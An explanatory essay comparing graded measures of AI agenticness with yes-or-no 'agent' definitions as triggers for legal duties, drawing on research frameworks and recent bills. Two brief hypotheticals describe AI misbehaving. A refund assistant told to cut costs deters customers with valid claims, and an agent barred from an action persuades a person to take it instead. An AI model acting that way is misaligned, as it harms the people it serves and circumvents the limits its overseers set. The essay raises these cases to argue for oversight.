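# Graded measures of agenticness versus a yes-or-no "agent" label as triggers for legal obligations

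## What agenticness is and how a legal duty can depend on it

An AI agent is software, now almost always built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching databases, running code, sending messages and spending money. An AI system is agentic if it chooses and takes actions towards a goal with some independence from human direction, and its agenticness is the degree to which it does so.

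Lawmakers who want duties for such systems (for example, testing before release or keeping a person on call to stop the system) must specify which systems the duties cover. A duty's trigger is the fact that brings it into force. The trigger can be a fact about the company, such as its revenue, or about the use, such as sorting job applications. It can also be how agentic the system is. In that case, drafters can either use a yes-or-no test of whether the system is an agent or increase the duties with its agenticness.

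The law may not need to look at agenticness at all. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) considers the simplest alternative, which is to treat an AI agent like a member of staff, since regulated firms have always been responsible for what their staff do. The paper objects that agents are less predictable than employees. Their decisions do not follow human mental processes, and an agent from an outside supplier may have a very different tolerance for risk from the firm that uses it, which the firm cannot easily spot or correct.

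### From a language model to an agentic system

A language model takes in text and produces text. To look up an order or move money, it needs other software around it, which engineers call the scaffold.

Suppose a retailer uses a model to help with refund requests, and a customer writes that a $38 kettle arrived cracked. The scaffold sends the model a block of text containing the retailer's standing instructions, the customer's message and a list of available tools. The model responds with a request, in a fixed format, to look up the order. The scaffold runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. On the second pass the model requests the refund policy, on the third it requests a payment of $38, and on the fourth it writes to the customer and the loop ends. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, a survey of how laws and policies define agentic AI, describe this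 as a cycle of reasoning, acting and observing. They hold that the move from a single pass to a loop is what makes a system agentic, which would give the law a fairly clear test.

Nobody wrote that sequence out beforehand. If the lookup had shown a two-year-old order, the model would probably have taken different steps. A conventional script that pays every claim under $50 only follows the steps its programmer wrote.

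Two further parts of the scaffold, permissions and approval points, determine how much the system can do. Permissions set which tools the model can call and within what limits. For example, the model may be allowed to read orders but not change them, or to pay out money only up to a set sum. At approval points, the scaffold stops and waits for a person. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from agents that need confirmation for every action to agents that complete many steps alone.

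So agenticness is a property of the whole system, and the model is only one part of it. Osmond and Jego write that a state-of-the-art model that only writes text has no agency, while a smaller, older model in a loop with write access to a database is highly agentic. The retailer could make its assistant much more agentic in an afternoon by editing a permissions file, without changing the model. That is a problem for any rule that fixes a system's legal status when a developer releases the model. The developer and the company that sets the permissions are also often different firms. Nannini and colleagues point out that EU law already imposes separate obligations on the maker of a general-purpose model and the provider of a system built on it.

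### The four characteristics

For a breakdown of agenticness into parts, the usual starting point is Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*. They decline to define agency as a yes-or-no property and instead name four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification is the degree to which a system can reach a goal that its operators or designers provide "without a concrete specification of how the goal is to be accomplished".
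- Directness of impact is the degree to which the system's actions affect the world "without mediation or intervention by a human".
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which the system acts as if its makers had designed or trained it "to achieve a particular quantifiable objective".
- Long-term planning is the degree to which the system makes decisions that depend on one another over time in order to reach a goal, or makes predictions a long way ahead. The distance that its connected decisions reach is its planning horizon.

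Chan and colleagues illustrate agenticness with a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, opens the results, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies, takes notes and edits the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and searches the internet for related work by itself. Their example in 2023 was WebGPT, a research model from OpenAI that could do this "to some extent"; commercial assistants now do it routinely. The user no longer has to specify which papers are relevant, which is more convenient, but Chan and colleagues add that the user may not be able to and so loses some control.

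Chan and colleagues treat autonomy as narrower than agenticness. They match it most closely to directness of impact, with some overlap with the other three characteristics. They describe many factory robots as autonomous but without agency, because the robots work for long periods without an operator but stay inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. This matters for legal drafting because statutes nearly always use the word "autonomy", and a rule that grades only autonomy may miss most of what underspecification and long-term planning add.

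The four definitions have no units, and Chan and colleagues assign no weights to them. If one system exceeds another on all four, the ranking is clear, but often the results will be mixed. The script that pays every claim under $50 has a very direct impact and almost no latitude in method. A research assistant that plans its own work for a week and then hands a memo to a human has wide latitude but little direct impact. The definitions don't determine which of the two is more agentic, so a law with a single scale would have to stipulate the answer.

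A high degree of agenticness does not move responsibility from people to software. Chan and colleagues emphasize this, drawing a comparison with employers who are liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. A legal duty that depends on agenticness still falls on a person or a company.

### One assistant in three configurations

The retailer's refund assistant can illustrate the characteristics. The case is realistic, since a client note on US law from the law firm Baker McKenzie gives an agent that answers complaints and issues refunds as its first example of an AI agent. Suppose the retailer can run the assistant in three ways.

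In configuration A, the assistant drafts replies, and a clerk reads, corrects and sends each one. In configuration B, the assistant chooses among several tools (order records, the refund policy, customer messages, the payment service) and pays refunds of up to $100 without approval, while a clerk decides on larger ones. In configuration C, the assistant has the same tools and limit as in B, but the retailer has told it to cut refund costs over the coming quarter, and it plans its own steps for weeks.

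| | A: drafts replies | B: pays refunds up to $100 | C: cuts refund costs over a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low. The retailer asks for one draft per message. | Moderate. The retailer sets the refund policy; the assistant picks the tools and their order. | High. The retailer names a result and leaves the method open. |
| Directness of impact | Low. A clerk stands between every draft and the customer. | High up to $100, low above it. | The same as B for any one payment. |
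| Goal-directedness | Low. It produces a plausible reply. | Moderate. It works until it has settled the claim. | High. It has one figure to bring down. |
| Planning horizon | One reply | A few linked steps, over minutes | Many linked steps, over weeks |

The largest change from A to B is in directness of impact, because money now leaves the company with no clerk involved. Directness hardly changes from B to C. No single payment that C makes is larger than one B could make, and an auditor who looked at payments one at a time might see no difference. But C could discover that asking for a photograph of the damage reduces the number of claims, and weeks later that asking for a second photograph reduces it further. Each request looks reasonable, but over the quarter a fair number of customers with valid claims may have given up, which nobody at the retailer asked for. Chan and colleagues expect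 harms of roughly this kind, delayed and spread over people the designers did not have in mind, to grow with agency.

The entries in the table are judgement calls. Another assessor might well rate B's underspecification as low, reasoning that a written refund policy leaves little undecided.

### Three forms of trigger

Suppose agenticness were a single number, *a*, and let *D*(*a*) be the burden of the duties on whoever makes or runs the system. Each form of trigger then corresponds to a different shape of *D*.

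Under a yes-or-no label, *D* is zero for every system outside the definition and takes one fixed value for every system inside it. The boundary could be a cut-off on the scale, but drafters usually write a list of features. California's Senate Bill 1106, a 2026 proposal, shows how the choice of features affects which systems are covered. In its June version, analysed in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1106 (Cabaldon)* (2026), a system counted as "agentic artificial intelligence" only if it had three capabilities at once, including reaching outside its own network or shell. The July version, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1106* (2026), covers a system that can pursue "multistep or abstract goals" by breaking them into tasks or delegating them, that adjusts its behaviour to results without waiting for the user, and that can act in the world, for example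 by using external tools. Configuration A does not meet the July definition, but C does. B probably does too, though the retailer's lawyers could argue that settling one claim at a time is not a multistep goal.

With tiers, *D* rises in steps. Two thresholds, *t*₁ and *t*₂, create three bands, and every system within a band has the same duties. In configuration A, the retailer might only have to tell customers that AI drafted the reply. In B, it might have to log every payment, and in C, it might have to test the system before launch and name a supervisor. Chinese guidelines from May 2026 call for "a classified and tiered framework" for agents, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China to Promote Innovative Development of AI Agents* (2026). Those tiers could be based on risk or sector rather than agenticness, so the phrase alone does not establish that the scheme is graded in Chan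 and colleagues' sense.

The last form is a duty that rises continuously, so that any increase in *a* brings some increase in *D*. A hypothetical example is compulsory insurance whose minimum cover rises with a score. The more familiar legal version is a standard of care, without numbers, that courts apply more strictly as the facts warrant. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports a current example. China's Supreme People's Court has issued an opinion under which the provider of software-based generative AI is liable only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, greater autonomy raises the duty of care of developers and providers relative to users. Such a standard needs no thresholds, but a retailer moving from B to C knows only that the court will expect more of it, and won't know how much more until there is a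 case.

### Where the law stands

No major jurisdiction has adopted a binding general definition of agentic AI. Osmond and Jego, who examined eleven legal and policy frameworks up to March 2026, found "no widely adopted, binding legal definition" in treaties, statutes or regulations. Agentic systems instead fall under broader terms such as "AI system".

The most important of those broader terms is "AI system", which Article 3(1) of the European Union's AI Act defines as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that may adapt after deployment. The system has objectives, stated or unstated, and infers from its input how to produce results that can affect the physical or digital world, for example a forecast, a piece of text or a decision. Nannini and colleagues report that neither the Act nor the draft technical standards under it use "agent" as a legal category.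 They call this a deliberate choice, meant to spare the legislature from rewriting the definition whenever AI architectures change. Autonomy can vary by degree under this definition, but the definition is still a yes-or-no test for being an AI system. All three configurations of the refund assistant pass that test, and Article 3(1) attaches no extra duty to C for its higher level of autonomy.

Guidance and policy documents do define these terms, but their definitions differ. Singapore's voluntary framework of January 2026, quoted in Raji and Bashir's *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), describes agentic AI as systems that use agents to plan across multiple steps, but also states that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent". A February 2026 OECD paper, quoted by the California committee, generally reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents working over extended periods.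 On that reading, configuration B is an AI agent but not agentic AI. China's May guidelines cover any intelligent system with autonomous capabilities for "perception, memory, decision-making, interaction, and execution", in the translation by the newsletter Sinocism. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) attributes the guidelines to the Cyberspace Administration and two other central bodies.

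An older definition, in the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, is legally binding. As Baker McKenzie notes, the Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that initiates an action or responds to records, wholly or partly "without review or action by an individual at the time". This yes-or-no label depends almost entirely on directness of impact. It seems to cover B and C but not A, where a clerk reviews everything. Its only effect is that a contract is not invalid merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided the agent's action is legally attributable to the person bound.

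Attempts to go further have so far remained proposals. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, told the California committee that SB 1106 would be the first US law, federal or state, to define agentic AI. The bill's new duties were modest and fell on the state government, which would have had to include agentic AI in a risk analysis and in an inventory of its own systems. The Assembly's appropriations committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reported in June that US Senator Mark Warner had proposed a federal registry of trusted agents and a requirement that agents operate like fiduciaries, meaning in their users' interest.

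Comparisons from October 2026 show a similar gap. The legal scholar Larry Catá Backer compared thirteen instruments on agentic AI. According to his abstract, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China's Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026), only two are binding legislation, the EU's AI Act and a Japanese statute on promoting AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) scores six regulatory regimes on how far they address agents specifically. Four score zero, and the other two score one point each, one because a voluntary framework mentions agentic use and the other because a technical standard lists autonomy as a risk factor. None of the six defines what it means to delegate a task to an AI system or to give it authority to act.

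## The case for scaling duties with agenticness

Researchers who favor a graded scheme argue that agenticness comes in degrees, that the harm a system can do tends to grow with it, and that the supervision needed to prevent that harm changes too. A law with only two classes, "agent" and "not an agent", gives the same duties to systems that need very different supervision. In the refund example, configuration C, which plans its own cost-cutting for a quarter, would have the same duties as B, which settles one claim at a time. These researchers disagree about what the law should grade, and only some have worked out what should follow from a grade.

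### Agency without a boundary

Chan and colleagues rejected a yes-or-no definition because they thought the different meanings of agency across fields made "confusion and disagreement common". Philosophers often connect agency with intention, sociologists contrast it with the social structures that constrain people, and reinforcement learning researchers, who train software through rewards, call whatever learns and decides an agent. People who cannot agree on what an agent is may still agree that one system is more agentic than another, and that is enough to anticipate harms.

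Chan and colleagues also wanted to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They draw on principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies delegation. A principal gives an agent a task without explaining how to do it, and the agent, who has different information and incentives, acts on the principal's behalf, sometimes over a long period. People can delegate a little or a lot. Chan and colleagues warn that anyone who thinks AI agency is impossible will fail to recognise when they are giving up some of their own agency. A yes-or-no label carries a milder form of that risk, because using a system just below the threshold doesn't count as delegation at all.

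Legislators could instead grade autonomy, but Chan and colleagues object that the word combines phenomena they want to keep apart. They give the example of factory robots, which they treat as autonomous but having no agency. A law that scaled duties with autonomy alone would impose heavy duties for a welding robot and light ones for an assistant that invents its own methods but has a clerk approve each step. The example fits awkwardly with the rest of their account, though. If autonomy is mostly directness of impact, which they say increases agency, the robots should have a little agency rather than none.

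In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI similarly saw "no clear line along which to draw a binary distinction" between agents and then-current systems such as GPT-4. They expected the field to keep advancing along several dimensions at once.

The lack of a natural boundary is weak support for graded duties by itself, since legislatures often draw lines through continuous quantities, such as a driver's blood alcohol. The case for grading also depends on the claim that different levels of agenticness call for different precautions.

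### Precautions that change with the degree

For Shavit and colleagues, a system is more agentic the harder the goals and surroundings it can cope with, the better it adapts and the less supervision it needs. They break agenticness into four components:

- Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. A system that answers analytical questions about law and programming has more of it than one that only sorts the questions by subject.
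- Environmental complexity covers the number of domains, parties and tools involved and the length of time. A program that plays any board game expertly has more of it than a chess program.
- Adaptability is how well the system reacts to the unexpected. Human customer-service staff have more of it than a rule-based phone menu.
- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably reach its goals with little human intervention. A car that drives itself in certain conditions has more of it than an ordinary car.

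Every component of agenticness depends partly on whether the system succeeds. A clumsy system that acts without supervision therefore scores lower than a competent one, although it may well do more damage. Under a statute that used this measure, a developer could argue that its product was too unreliable to trigger the duties. Chan and colleagues' directness of impact avoids this problem because it covers any action that affects the world without human intervention, whether or not the action succeeds.

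The white paper then proposes seven practices, beginning with testing whether a system suits its task and ending with ensuring that someone can switch it off. Several become harder as agenticness rises. Testing, for example, becomes harder because small error rates compound over long sequences of actions. If the refund assistant gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a four-step refund in configuration B without an error about 96% of the time. It completes a 100-step plan in configuration C without an error only about 37% of the time, so C needs a stricter test than B.

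Bans on particular actions also become less effective as systems become more agentic. Shavit and colleagues note that an agent barred from an action could email a person and persuade them to take it instead. The company running the agent therefore has to control and monitor its channels to the outside world as well as forbid particular actions. Shutting an agent down can also leave tasks half-finished. If someone stops an agent that has invited only two of a meeting's five participants, those two still need to be told. For longer and more complex tasks, Shavit and colleagues suspect that the clean-up might require an agent.

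These examples support the claim that precautions should grow with agenticness, but Shavit and colleagues did not turn them into a legal scheme. They wanted at least one person or company to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm, and they hoped that their practices would help courts decide what reasonable care requires. They wrote that they did not yet have strong recommendations on how to structure accountability. They also thought that many or all of the practices would apply under other definitions of agenticness, so little of their advice depends on the four components.

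### Four scales instead of one

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, connect kinds of oversight to dimensions of agenticness. They argue that without gradations of autonomy, regulators may apply identical standards to very different agents and create "either unnecessary barriers or dangerous oversight gaps". An agent that only executes a predefined workflow may need little oversight, while one that acts independently may need safety checks and monitoring. A standard designed for one of them would either leave the independent agent under-supervised or burden the workflow agent for no benefit.

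Four dimensions are graded from 0 to 5. The "principal" in the table is the person, or occasionally the AI system, that directs the agent.

| Level | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Only observes | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | One automated task; direct oversight of the rest | Constrained impact in a simulation | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
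| 2 | A range of tasks; the principal stays ready to take over | For example, constrained impact through human intermediaries | One goal, with a more complex sequence of actions | A family of related tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Most tasks; the principal gives input on critical decisions | For example, constrained impact in the physical world | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Several domains that use different cognitive abilities |
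| 4 | All tasks, in certain circumstances | For example, intermediate impact in the physical world | Balances and sequences many subgoals | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | All tasks, without oversight | Comprehensive control of a physical environment | Creates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

The autonomy scale adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Efficacy, the ability to perceive and change an environment, comes from a matrix that combines the system's impact (constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) with its environment (simulated, mediated by people or physical). If each is ranked from 1 to 3, every entry in the matrix equals impact plus environment minus one, and a system that only observes gets zero. A robot with constrained impact in a physical space scores 3 (1 + 3 − 1), as does a system with intermediate impact that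 works through people (2 + 2 − 1).

In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, one step up in impact counts as much as one step towards the physical world. They give no evidence for this equal weighting. They describe the matrix as initial guidance, expect its weightings to need adjustment, and suggest adding factors such as speed and reversibility.

They rate four systems, all now old: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model with tools such as a browser; and Waymo's driverless cars.

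| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The profiles are a good argument against a single scale. A duty that began at autonomy level 3 would cover AlphaGo, which can affect only a game of Go, but not ChatGPT-3.5, which can influence what its users believe and decide. Waymo ranks above Claude on autonomy and efficacy but below it on generality, and no fact about the two systems determines which is more agentic overall.

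Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep the scores separate so that each can inform a different part of oversight. Periodic review may be enough at autonomy level 1, while level 4 may call for continuous monitoring and a way to override the system. Efficacy indicates how much harm is possible, so a robot or a system that controls infrastructure would need an impact assessment that a contained simulation would not. Goal complexity affects how an assessor can check the system's behaviour. An assessor can compare a document summary with one written by a person, but would need more advanced methods to judge a long plan full of trade-offs. Generality helps determine whether the rules can be limited to one sector.

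The efficacy scale has no suitable category for the refund assistant in configuration B. "Mediated" environments are those where the system acts only through human intermediaries, and "physical" ones involve tangible objects. The assistant fits neither category because it sends money to a customer with no human in between and touches no object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place Claude 3.5 Sonnet "primarily" in a mediated environment, while noting that it can also act more directly through other software. Most of the agents that a new law would cover are software of this kind, so regulators would most often apply the scale to the systems it classifies least well.

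A profile also goes out of date when a system gains tools or memory, or reaches more users. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel leave open the question of when one agent becomes a different one, but they recommend reappraising each deployment regularly.

### Thresholds that move

Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, propose dimensional governance, an approach to regulation built around reappraisal. They repeat two familiar objections to fixed categories, that the same model can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, and that developers keep updating it. They add that a system's real authority can grow even if nobody changes the software. For example, a hospital introduces a diagnostic tool as advice, but clinicians come to trust it and eventually rarely override it. The tool now makes the decisions in practice, though the hospital's accountability rules still treat it as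 an adviser. Similarly, the retailer's configuration A becomes close to B once the clerk sends every draft unread.

Their approach follows three dimensions:

- Decision authority is who makes the decision: the human, the machine or some combination.
- Process autonomy is how far the system operates without human intervention, supervision or control.
- Accountability is how responsibility for the outcome is distributed, including whether people can contest a decision and get redress.

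The dimensions of agenticness interact. A fraud detector that runs by itself all day may need modest safeguards if it only flags payments for a person to review, but much stronger ones if it declines payments itself.

The regulator then measures systems on the dimensions, sets thresholds based on evidence, and adjusts the thresholds as more evidence comes in, while the dimensions stay the same. One threshold comes where humans can no longer check every output and have to rely on samples. The retailer's clerk can read all her drafts at forty a day, but not at four thousand. Past that point, Engin and Hand would shift oversight to statistical audits and better handling of exceptions. Another threshold comes where a system stops recommending and starts deciding, which in their view calls for stronger powers to override it and formal accountability rules.

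Proponents defend movable thresholds by comparison with other fields. Lenders score borrowers on a continuous scale and move the cut-off with the economy and how much risk they are willing to take. They can also define "good" and "bad" customers in a way that makes the two classes easier to predict. Doctors calculate body-mass index by dividing weight in kilograms by the square of height in metres, then classify patients as "overweight" from 25 and "obese" from 30. In both cases the categories remain useful even though everyone knows that people chose the cut-offs.

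The comparisons to credit scores and body-mass index help Engin and Hand less than they suggest. A lender can correct a bad score after finding out which borrowers default, but nobody later observes a system's "true" decision authority in the same way. Body-mass index is calculated from height and weight, which have units. Engin and Hand acknowledge that authority, autonomy and accountability are different, but reply that governments rely on other constructed measures, such as GDP and inflation. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the measurement is impossible in principle, but Engin and Hand leave building and validating the measures to future research.

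They also warn that, under their own proposal, rules could change too quickly and cause "regulatory uncertainty and operational confusion". They compare the problem to the trade-off between bias and variance in statistics. A model that is too simple misses real patterns, while one that is too flexible fits random noise as if it were a pattern. Similarly, rigid categories miss real changes in AI systems, and over-sensitive ones react to fluctuations that do not matter. In their example of autism diagnosis, changes to the criteria in 1987 and 1994 directly affected how many people received the diagnosis. If a regulator moved a threshold for AI systems, a company could acquire new duties for a product it had not changed.

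Engin and Hand answer that companies would still have a kind of certainty. They would know the dimensions, the current thresholds and the process for changing them, though not whether a system would stay low-risk. A large company with a compliance department could probably plan around that. For a small company deciding whether to build a product at all, a published process seems a poor substitute for a fixed classification.

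### Moving liability from user to developer

Two proposals attach more definite consequences to a level. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, builds on *Levels of Autonomy*, a workshop paper by Soder, Smakman and colleagues (2024). Under this proposal, the level would determine who pays when an agent causes harm. Its guiding idea, that liability should follow control, comes from British law on self-driving vehicles.

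Interface places an agent on one of five levels according to how broad its functions are, who decides when it acts and how it does the task, and which tools and environments it can reach. At levels 1 and 2, the agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision, and the user remains largely liable. At level 5, it decides and acts with minimal human intervention, and developers bear more of the liability. The brief is less clear about liability at level 3. In its summary, responsibility starts to shift at that level, but its main text groups the users of level 3 agents with those who are still "in charge".

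The levels also bear on strict liability, which makes someone pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. Courts and legislatures usually reserve it for abnormally dangerous activities. Interface thinks agents at levels 1 to 3 are unlikely to be dangerous enough to warrant it. At level 4, it depends on built-in checks, such as user approval for transactions. At level 5, strict liability may be appropriate.

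Interface's best argument for grading is that it could encourage developers to limit their agents' autonomy. If a level 5 agent had to meet a higher standard of care, its developer might prefer to sell a level 3 or 4 version with explicit control points. If the law ignored the levels, developers would have little reason to build those controls. A yes-or-no label gives a weaker incentive, because adding an approval step doesn't reduce a company's duties unless it takes the product outside the definition of an agent.

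Interface points out that if less control always meant less liability, a user could carelessly deploy a highly autonomous agent and leave the developer liable for the harm. It therefore wants both parties to keep some responsibility, with users responsible for choosing and overseeing the agent with care. That is sensible, but it means that the agent's level of autonomy alone cannot decide a case.

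Interface sorts everyone into "users" and "developers", but the retailer could be both. Developers include anyone who builds the model, supplies the scaffold or otherwise shapes what the agent can do. A retailer that raises the refund limit in a permissions file has arguably done the last of these, so it could be both the user whose liability shrinks and the developer whose liability grows.

Interface acknowledged in its April 2025 brief that there was little evidence that the liability rules in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act produce the intended incentives. The Act was then a year old, and self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads. The Act also requires authorisation before a vehicle goes on the road, while AI agents had no comparable regime.

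### Certifying a maximum level

The other proposal would certify how autonomously an agent may act. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. They treat it as a design decision, separate from capability (how well the agent performs) and from agency (its capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on its tools). An agent that runs unsupervised all day but can only use a calculator has more autonomy and less agency than one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback.

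Their five levels correspond to roles for the user. To illustrate them, they keep the model, the tools and the request the same (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States) and change only the user's role:

1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand, for example by suggesting searches.
2. As a collaborator, the user edits the agent's plan, takes on some of the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time.
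3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and preferences, but the agent leads and the user may have no means of taking direct control.
4. As an approver, the user only deals with obstacles and consequential actions, such as supplying a password or confirming the report's format.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

An autonomy certificate would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its technical specifications and environment. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government agency or a nonprofit, runs private tests, then issues the certificate or asks for revisions. A developer that adds a tool or moves the agent to a new environment has to renew the certificate,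 though Feng and colleagues would allow a faster procedure for minor changes. Renewal would catch a retailer's changes to the permissions file, as long as someone reports them.

Feng and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with their levels. They criticise companies' safety frameworks for treating success at an autonomous task as a threshold for risk. Suppose a level 5 agent can earn revenue by itself, while a level 4 agent needs a user to click "approve" first. If the approval is a formality, the risks are similar, even though the level 5 agent looks more dangerous. Likewise, a level 4 certificate proves that the agent asks for approval, but the value of asking depends on whether anyone thinks before answering. Feng and colleagues list how to prevent "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open question.

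Other authors have taken up the scheme. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, uses the split between autonomy and capability. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which helps companies classify the agents they build for internal use, adopts the five levels and requires stricter controls at higher ones. The compendium also includes an older scale on which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3. Feng and colleagues put "collaborator" at level 2 and "consultant" at level 3, because their terms describe the user. Anyone who writes such levels into a rule will therefore have to specify which scale they mean.

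### Which proposals specify duties, and what they leave out

None of these proposals contains a full schedule of duties that a legislature could enact. Interface, with a rule of thumb for liability, and Feng and colleagues, with a certification procedure, come closest. Interface's rule mostly transfers responsibility between parties, so it isn't quite the rising burden *D*(*a*) of a graded scheme, except at the highest levels of agenticness, where strict liability applies. The other frameworks classify systems and at most sketch what oversight should follow.

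The next table compares the proposals with Chan and colleagues' four characteristics. The last column involves some judgement, because most of the proposals mention more characteristics than they grade.

| Proposal | What follows from a higher degree | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | No specific duty; a stronger need to anticipate harm | Nothing, since the four characteristics are theirs |
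| Shavit and colleagues | More precautions, as good practice | Goal-directedness, which they assume; underspecification enters only through adaptability |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Suggested oversight for each dimension | Goal-directedness; underspecification has no scale of its own |
| Engin and Hand | Different oversight beyond each threshold | Goal-directedness, planning horizon and most of underspecification |
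| Interface | Liability moves towards the developer; strict liability possible at level 5 | Goal-directedness and planning horizon |
| Feng and colleagues | The agent needs a certificate for that level | Goal-directedness; the levels record who plans, but do not measure how far ahead |

Directness of impact appears in some form in every row. Only Chan and colleagues' list has a scale for goal-directedness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's goal complexity is a different measure, since a system can pursue a very simple goal relentlessly.

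This omission matters for the refund assistant. Between B and C, the retailer kept the tools and the $100 limit the same but gave the assistant one figure to reduce over a quarter. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale would probably reflect the longer chain of subgoals, and Interface's might reflect the more open-ended task. But a clerk approves refunds above $100 in both configurations, so under Feng and colleagues' levels the user is an approver in both, and the same level 4 certificate could cover them. The assistant would still be within its certified level when customers with valid claims give up after the second request for a photograph.

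## The case for a yes-or-no definition

Supporters of a yes-or-no definition argue that it lets a firm know its legal duties before it launches a product. If the law contains a short list of features, a retailer can compare a planned refund assistant with the list before spending money on it. An inspector can check for the same features in the assistant's configuration files. In a dispute, a judge only has to decide whether the assistant had those features on a particular day, rather than choose between an expert who rates its autonomy at level 3 and another who rates it at level 4. This argument assumes that different people would apply the list in the same way.

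The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made a similar argument in its analysis of SB 1106, the bill to define agentic AI. A firm's obligations and liability can depend on whether a statute covers it, so the committee thought nobody should have to "parse highly technical questions about system design" to find out.

### When it pays to decide in advance

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of two kinds of legal command. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Under a standard, that decision comes afterwards, as when a court judges whether a driver's speed was reasonable. Rules typically cost more to create, because lawmakers have to work out answers in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use, because people have to predict what a court will decide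 and the court then has to decide it.

A rule is therefore the better investment when many people will use it. Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* each time someone applies it, while a standard costs *S* to write and *s* to apply. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of applications exceeds (*R* − *S*)/(*s* − *r*). As an invented example, if the rule costs $2 million to write and $1,000 per firm to apply, and the standard costs $200,000 to write and $10,000 per firm in legal advice, the rule is cheaper once more than 200 firms apply it. Far more than 200 firms use AI agents, so on this reasoning a definition written in advance seems worth its cost. But if the technology changes so much that lawmakers have to rewrite the definition every two years, the savings from each version must cover its cost within that time.

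Kaplow also expected people to be more likely to do what the law requires if they can find out cheaply what that is. A small retailer that can't afford advice about a standard may guess what it requires.

This analysis helps the yes-or-no side less than it first appears, because Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. He still treats the two as distinct in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). Five tiers with published boundaries are therefore a rule in his sense, though a more detailed one. A yes-or-no label with vague terms is partly a standard, because the retailer may not know whether settling one claim is a "multistep" goal until a court decides. Kaplow's analysis thus favours both a clear label and clear tiers over a sliding duty of care like the one in the Chinese Supreme People's Court's opinion.

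The case for a label over tiers also depends on one boundary being easier to write and check than several, which it probably is. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four scales, with six levels each, allow 1,296 different profiles. Even if a regulator grouped those into three tiers, a firm would have to establish four scores before it knew its tier. However, the simpler law will cover some systems that need no supervision and miss some that do.

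### A difference in kind

Legal certainty could justify even an arbitrary boundary. Osmond and Jego make the stronger claim that agentic systems have a natural boundary. They call the opposing view the "levels of autonomy" fallacy and find it in the EU's AI Act, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework and a 2020 Singaporean framework.

Osmond and Jego argue that an engineer turns a chatbot into an agent by putting the model in a loop that runs its commands to tools and returns the results to it, not by supervising it less. They define autonomy as the absence of a step in which a human confirms the model's command before it runs, and the engineer has either built that step or not. A scale from "fully manual" to "fully autonomous" implies that chatbots and agents differ only in how much a human is present. Osmond and Jego think this distracts regulators from the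 decisions they should audit, such as which commands the developer permits.

A structural boundary would also help identify who is responsible. Suppose a company takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and gives it write access to a customer database. Osmond and Jego argue that the AI Act, with its division between providers and deployers, has no clear way to assign liability for what this combination does. If building the loop triggered the duty, the duty would fall on that company.

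The argument shows that a system with a loop differs in kind from one without, but not that all systems with loops are alike. Configurations B and C of the refund assistant run the same loop, but only C could wear down customers over a quarter. Osmond and Jego's own wording allows for such differences. They describe some systems as "highly agentic" and others as having "very limited real-world agency", and the definition they propose to regulators requires "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree.

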